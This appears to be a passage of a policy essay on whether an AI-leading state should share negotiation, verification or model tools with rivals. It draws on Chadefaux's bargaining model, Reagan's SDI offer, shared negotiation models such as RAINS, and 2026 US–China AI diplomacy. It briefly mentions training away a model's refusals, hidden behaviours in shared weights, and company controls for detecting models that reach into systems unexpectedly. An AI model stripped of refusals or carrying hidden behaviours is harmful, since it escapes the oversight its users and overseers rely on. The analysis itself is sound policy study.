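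Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that produced its own results. The main outcome was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described it on television the next day, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

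The understanding requires little of the Leader. It has no published text, no penalty and no means of checking compliance, so it is close to what Patell and Guest call cheap talk. It also doesn't restrict AI advice, since a diplomat who reads out clauses drafted by an AI counts as a human involved in the decision. Regular talks can still help each side notice a change in the other's intentions, and they provide a place to negotiate stronger commitments. Mazarr similarly sees formal pledges of restraint as a baseline to build on, because the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

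Meanwhile the United States was tightening its limits on the Laggard. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued a new rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent adds that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government can hold both positions, but Beijing has little reason to see an effort to keep the lead as restraint.

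The other new institution is a domestic one, the White House accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

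On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies agreed to deadlines under the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for internal controls meant to detect models that reach into computer systems in unexpected ways. An independent committee of each board "will aim" to meet by the same date.

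These measures may make American AI safer, but they don't bind the Leader in its dealings with other countries. The signatories are companies, and no foreign government has a right to see the audits or complain about a breach. The published commitments don't limit how the United States may use the companies' models against a rival, in war or in negotiation. If the auditors published their findings, the accord could help a Laggard by giving it another independent source on what American laboratories were doing.

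By the tests above, neither institution binds the Leader yet, since it would lose almost nothing by abandoning either. Trump has also said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes a stronger commitment unlikely soon. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A written version of the understanding on human control would be a modest request in Miami, because Xi and Bessent have both already spoken in favour of human control.

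## Would sharing the tools early remove the danger?

A Leader that practises restraint keeps its advantage and promises not to abuse it, but it could instead share some of that advantage. If its rivals had equally good advisers and inspectors, the Leader would have less to exploit and they would have to rely on fewer of its promises.

The theory behind this idea comes from Chadefaux (2011), *Bargaining over power*. In most models of preventive war, two states bargain over territory or money while the balance of power changes on its own. Chadefaux points out that states can also bargain over the sources of their power, such as missiles, fleets and troop positions. In his model, a declining state and a rising state divide a territory and a stock of military resources in each of two periods. A state's chance of winning a war in the second period depends on its share of the resources after the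 first. The rising state can therefore hand over some resources immediately, which makes it too weak to demand much more later, so the declining state doesn't have to trust a promise of future generosity. If both states are fully informed, war never happens in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

Chadefaux concludes that when a power shift does lead to war, something must have made this kind of bargain impossible or not worth making. This claim is hard to refute, because a historian can usually find some obstacle after the fact. His examples do show that states have tried such bargains. In the eighteenth century Choiseul, the French foreign minister, held his rebuilt navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. In 1922 the United States, whose fleet was growing fastest, agreed to scrap 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished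 ones, which eased British fears. The American example is weaker evidence, since Congress might never have paid for the larger fleet.

### Which side has to give something up

In Chadefaux's model, the rising state gives up power, but a Leader that shares its tools as its lead runs out is the declining state, so the bargain works differently. The arithmetic below applies the two-period model to this case and is not Chadefaux's.

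In the two-period example, each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The Leader's chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and it attacked because war was worth 1.5 to it and the best peace only 1.4. If sharing the tools lowers its current chance to 0.75 and leaves the later one unchanged, war is also worth 1.4, so the Leader no longer gains by attacking. But sharing may also help the Laggards catch up faster. If the Leader's later chance drops to 0.2, the best peace is worth only 1.3, and the Leader's current chance has to fall to 0.7 to remove the motive for war.

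Sharing the tools early can make matters worse if the Laggards absorb the help slowly. If sharing lowered the Leader's chance of winning only to 0.78 today but to 0.2 later, war would be worth 1.46 to the Leader and peace 1.3. The Leader's gain from attacking would grow from 0.1 to 0.16.

Even when sharing would prevent war, the Leader has little reason to agree to it. Sharing makes war less attractive to the Leader without making peace any better, so the Leader gets 1.4 instead of the 1.5 it could have had by attacking first. Sharing is needed only if the Leader is willing to fight a preventive war, and such a Leader would refuse to share. The main exception is a government that distrusts its successors. It might share now so that a more aggressive government would later gain nothing from war.

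In the same example, having the Laggard limit its own future forces, as Chadefaux proposes, leaves both sides better off than war would. The Leader could make such a limit easier to accept by sharing tools that matter little in war.

Sharing helps the Leader most before its lead begins, because the Leader is then the rising state, as in Chadefaux's model. In the 100-month example, a Laggard preferred war if the Leader's chance of winning was about to jump from 0.5 to 0.7, but not if it would reach only 0.6. Sharing that limited the Leader's peak chance of winning to 0.6 could therefore leave both sides better off than war.

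However, that result assumes the Laggard gets the best terms it could hope for. If the two sides had equally good advisers and split the savings from avoiding war evenly, the Laggard would prefer peace only if the Leader's chance of winning peaked below about 0.556. If the Leader's advisers could hold the Laggard to the worst terms it would accept, that threshold would fall to about 0.505. Sharing its negotiating advice would therefore let the Leader keep a military lead of about five percentage points without provoking an attack, instead of almost none.

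### What the Leader could hand over

Chadefaux counts knowledge among the things a state usually can't give up, and a Laggard can't make its researchers unlearn what they know. But he argues that knowledge adds to power mostly in combination with material things, and suggests modelling power as *M*<sup>*a*</sup>*I*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, where *M* is material strength and *I* is everything immaterial. If *a* is one half, a Laggard that doubled the quality of its software could cancel the gain in power by halving its computing. A Leader can shrink its lead more easily, because it can share its knowledge without losing it, though it can't take back what it has shared.

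The Leader would lose almost no bargaining advantage by sharing verification tools, and it benefits if both sides can check a treaty. The main drawback is the targeting problem described earlier, because a recipient could use a tool that finds missile launchers against the Leader or a third country. The recipient could also practise evading the tool in private. In the earlier treaty example, the Leader's tool detected 60 percent of violations, and a detection rate of 20 percent was enough to deter cheating. If practice halved the tool's detection rate to 30 percent for everyone, cheating would still leave either side 0.5 worse off on average, so both would have reason to comply. The Leader could not recall the tool, but it could stop updating it. Recipients would want protection against rigging, which is easiest to provide with simple devices that both sides design.

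Sharing a negotiation adviser would end the Leader's whole lead in bargaining skill but give the Laggard very little help in war, provided the same system does not also plan campaigns. The earlier treaty was worth 0.2 units a month to the two sides together. If the Leader shared its adviser and they split the gains evenly for 100 months, each would get 10. If it did not share, the Leader would get 12 from a lasting treaty on its own terms but only 7.6 if the Laggard waited out the lead. It should therefore share only if it expects the Laggard to refuse any other deal.

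The Laggard would also have to trust a borrowed adviser. Suppose its own adviser would win it 0.08 a month, an honest borrowed one 0.1, and a rigged borrowed one 0.05. It should rely on the borrowed adviser only if it thinks the chance of rigging is below 40 percent.

The Leader could also give hosted access, running the model on its own machines and letting the recipient send in questions. This would add the least to the recipient's military power, because the Leader can refuse military requests, limit use and see what the recipient asks. The Leader can also withdraw access at once. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft did this to an ally of its own government, so a rival state should expect worse in a crisis. The rival would also have to send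 its red lines to the Leader's computers. These risks make hosted access the hardest form of sharing for a rival to accept, although it is the easiest for the Leader to offer.

A Laggard that holds the model weights can run the model in private, and nobody else can switch it off. It can train away the model's refusals, so sharing the weights also shares any ability the model has in hacking or military planning. But the weights may contain hidden behaviours, and a Laggard with few chips could not run as many copies as the Leader.

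Chadefaux notes that if a capability comes only in large units, a state may have to choose between giving too little to satisfy its rival and giving so much that it becomes the one afraid of the future. This problem applies well to weights. Hosted access avoids it because the Leader can offer access in small amounts. A Leader could do something similar with weights by releasing an older or smaller model, which might still be good enough to keep a Laggard out of ruinous deals.

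### Why either side might refuse

A Leader that shared its tools with one Laggard could strengthen that Laggard against its own neighbours. If the United States gave China a system that could locate mobile launchers, India would have reason to object. A similar problem arises in Chadefaux's simplified three-state model, where a state that gives up strength to satisfy one neighbour weakens itself against another, and war can follow even though everyone is fully informed. The model leaves out alliances, so it shows only that the problem is possible.

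Domestic politics is another obstacle to sharing. In 1930, an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after he accepted the London naval limits, which many on the Japanese right saw as a betrayal. Private companies own the best AI tools, so a government that wanted to share them would have to pay or compel the companies, and investors would resist.

A Laggard might also refuse a genuine offer. A free foreign tool could put the Laggard's own AI companies out of business and leave it dependent on the Leader's updates. This was apparently part of Beijing's reasoning about American chips. A Laggard that expects to catch up within two years may prefer to wait rather than owe its rival a favour.

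### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

The best-known offer of this kind came from President Reagan. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Nuclear Museum explains that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev feared the shield would give the United States a first-strike advantage. Even a shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. At Geneva in 1985 Reagan offered to share the system, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible.

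Reagan tried again when he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the American notes of the first afternoon, published as the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. The next morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one.

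This is close to the argument for sharing AI tools early, and Gorbachev rejected it. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* repeats a New York Times report quoting him as saying, "I don't believe you're going to share it." He also noted that the Americans would not even share oil-drilling technology. Washington was then restricting exports of much less sensitive equipment to the Soviet Union. A Laggard that could not buy the Leader's best chips would have similar reason to doubt the Leader's offer to share its best AI.

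The order of events also made the offer hard to accept. Under the final American proposal, both sides would halve their strategic weapons in five years and eliminate their ballistic missiles in ten, after which either could deploy defences. The Soviet Union would have given up its main means of retaliation by the time it learned whether the United States would keep its word. The technology also did not exist yet, so Reagan had nothing to hand over as proof.

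The Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), shows that the talks ended over a different point. Gorbachev wanted the United States to keep SDI tests inside laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. In Chadefaux's terms, Gorbachev was asking the United States to hold back the source of the power shift while the missile cuts took place. Reagan said that accepting would hurt him badly at home, and Gorbachev said his own colleagues would call him a fool if he allowed tests in space. Gorbachev's disbelief in the offer to share SDI was therefore only one reason the talks failed. But he could have checked from the start whether the United States was keeping to the testing limit, whereas sharing depended on what a later American president chose to do.

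### Two models that rivals could share

Negotiators have had more success with simpler shared tools. In the 1970s, governments at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea negotiated what companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules on the deep seabed. Developing countries expected mining to be very profitable and wanted high charges, while industrial countries warned that high charges would prevent it. Nobody had yet run a commercial mine, so neither side could prove its case.

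A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer model of a mine's costs and returns, which delegates could use to see how a proposed set of charges would affect a mining company's profits. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined this model and three others used in policy negotiations. He found that when such models appear independent and credible, they can help the parties learn and find gains for both sides. They also let a negotiator move from a fixed position without seeming to concede to an opponent.

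The model came from the richest mining country, and an American government programme helped pay for it. Delegates could accept it anyway because the team published its assumptions and answered questions at seminars hosted by church groups that followed the talks. The model also dealt with a narrow question on which both sides were uncertain. Under the agreed text, the international authority's share of a mine's net proceeds could rise from 35 percent to 70 percent as the mine became more profitable, so each side could sign expecting its own forecast to be right.

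The United States rejected the treaty in 1982, as Sebenius's *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) describes. A shared model had helped rivals agree on the financial terms, which survived, but President Reagan objected to much of the rest, including a rule that would have made mining companies sell their technology to the International Seabed Authority's own mining enterprise. That rule helped drive away the leading country, and a later agreement dropped it in 1994. The Authority later took a similar modeling approach, hiring another MIT group to compare ways of charging mining companies, as the MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) explains.

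The second case began with acid rain, which crossed borders between Cold War opponents. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had members from both blocs. Its RAINS model linked energy use and sulphur emissions to the damage they caused in other countries. *Acid Rain* describes how a policymaker could choose a country's energy path and pollution controls and then see the effects. By the mid-1990s RAINS ran on an ordinary personal computer, so a ministry could run it itself.

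Both blocs had helped to build RAINS. IIASA records that Poland's meteorological institute was a major collaborator and that Dutch institutes and a Dutch ministry also took part. According to AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, RAINS brought together scientists from East and West and became a basis for negotiating protocols. In 1994 European governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions by different amounts in different countries, based partly on where cuts would do the most good.

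IIASA's *The RAINS Model* says negotiators could not have reached a later agreement on several pollutants without a model like RAINS. IIASA has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because many pollutants and countries were involved at once. But *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that governments took the first step in 1985 without an integrated model. That step was a uniform cut, which takes much less calculation.

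Both models addressed a factual problem the governments shared, and each government still decided for itself how hard to bargain. Neither model estimated the worst deal a rival would accept, and that estimate is what makes an AI adviser valuable to one side. Experts could also check the models' equations, whereas nobody can tell whom a large AI model favours by reading through it. If every delegation relied on the same AI model, they would all miss the same things and could mistake a slight bias for a point of agreement.

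The stakes over acid rain were also lower than in arms control. Sebenius warns that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash, but acid rain was an unusually favorable case. According to IVL, the Swedish environmental research institute, it opened a dialogue between East and West when the Cold War strained most other contact, and governments accepted the scientific results as a basis for policy. The best candidate for early sharing between AI rivals may therefore be a joint model of one technical question in the treaty, such as how much computing a given electricity supply could support.

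### Open and restricted models in 2026

Companies make most of the decisions about sharing today. Chinese developers publish the weights of many strong models, including the GLM 5.1 that did well in TERMS-Bench, so a small foreign ministry can already download a capable model for advice without the Leader's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have limited access to their strongest models, largely because of their potential use in cyberattacks. Neither company offers its services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms.

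These restrictions protect a lead in negotiation, though that was not their purpose. The same general model drafts clauses and finds software flaws, so a company that withholds it because of one ability also withholds the other. The effect is limited if a slightly weaker open model negotiates nearly as well, as the negotiation tests suggest it might. Restrictions matter more for verification, where a tool might need the strongest model to find a well-hidden violation.

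Governments that are shut out, or fear they will be, have looked for substitutes. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China has offered to host in Shanghai. The Soviet Union responded similarly to INTELSAT by founding its own satellite organisation. France's armed forces have turned to the French developer Mistral for models they can run on their own systems. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released a model called Apertus and published its training data as well as its weights, which makes it harder to conceal unwanted behaviour in the model.

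These governments' choices suggest that restrictions push Laggards towards tools the Leader cannot influence, although none of the governments was reacting to a treaty negotiation and several had wanted their own AI industries anyway. Openness does not guarantee trust either, since some governments banned DeepSeek from their devices even though the company publishes its models' weights.

### Who should have the tools

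Forethought argues that some tools do harm if only a few people have them. Its main example is "charter tech", AI that analyses a constitution, charter or treaty and predicts how people could exploit its rules. A user who finds a weakness can repair it or exploit it. Suppose a draft treaty limits large computing centres but defines them by the number of chips in one building, so a state could evade the limit by splitting its chips between two. If only the Leader's system detects this loophole, the Leader can leave the wording alone and split its chips later, but the delegations can close it before signing if all their systems detect it.

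Wide access could also help people who want to do harm. Forethought accepts that coordination tools could help companies collude, criminals organise or a small group plot a coup, and that they might empower bad actors as much as good ones. Confidential versions are the most worrying, because outsiders cannot see what the parties have agreed. Forethought still favours developing some of these tools carefully, because it thinks others will build them anyway and good coordination may be nearly essential for managing advanced AI. But it calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question and asks for more analysis.

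The two worries apply to different tools. A treaty analyser works on a text that every party already has, and its findings are of little use to a criminal gang. Forethought considers the potential for misuse low if such tools are widely available. A private channel for making and enforcing secret deals is more dangerous if misused, and so is a general model that can attack computer systems. A Leader could release the analyser to everyone and restrict the other two, as long as it could separate the analyser from the general model underneath. An older open model with good instructions might be enough to run the analyser.

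Free access to the software would not make all delegations equal, because a poor one might also need computing time. Timing would matter too, because a delegation that receives an analyser during the talks can ask for better wording. If it receives the analyser only after signing, it can only look for loopholes alongside everyone else, and the Leader may already have found them.
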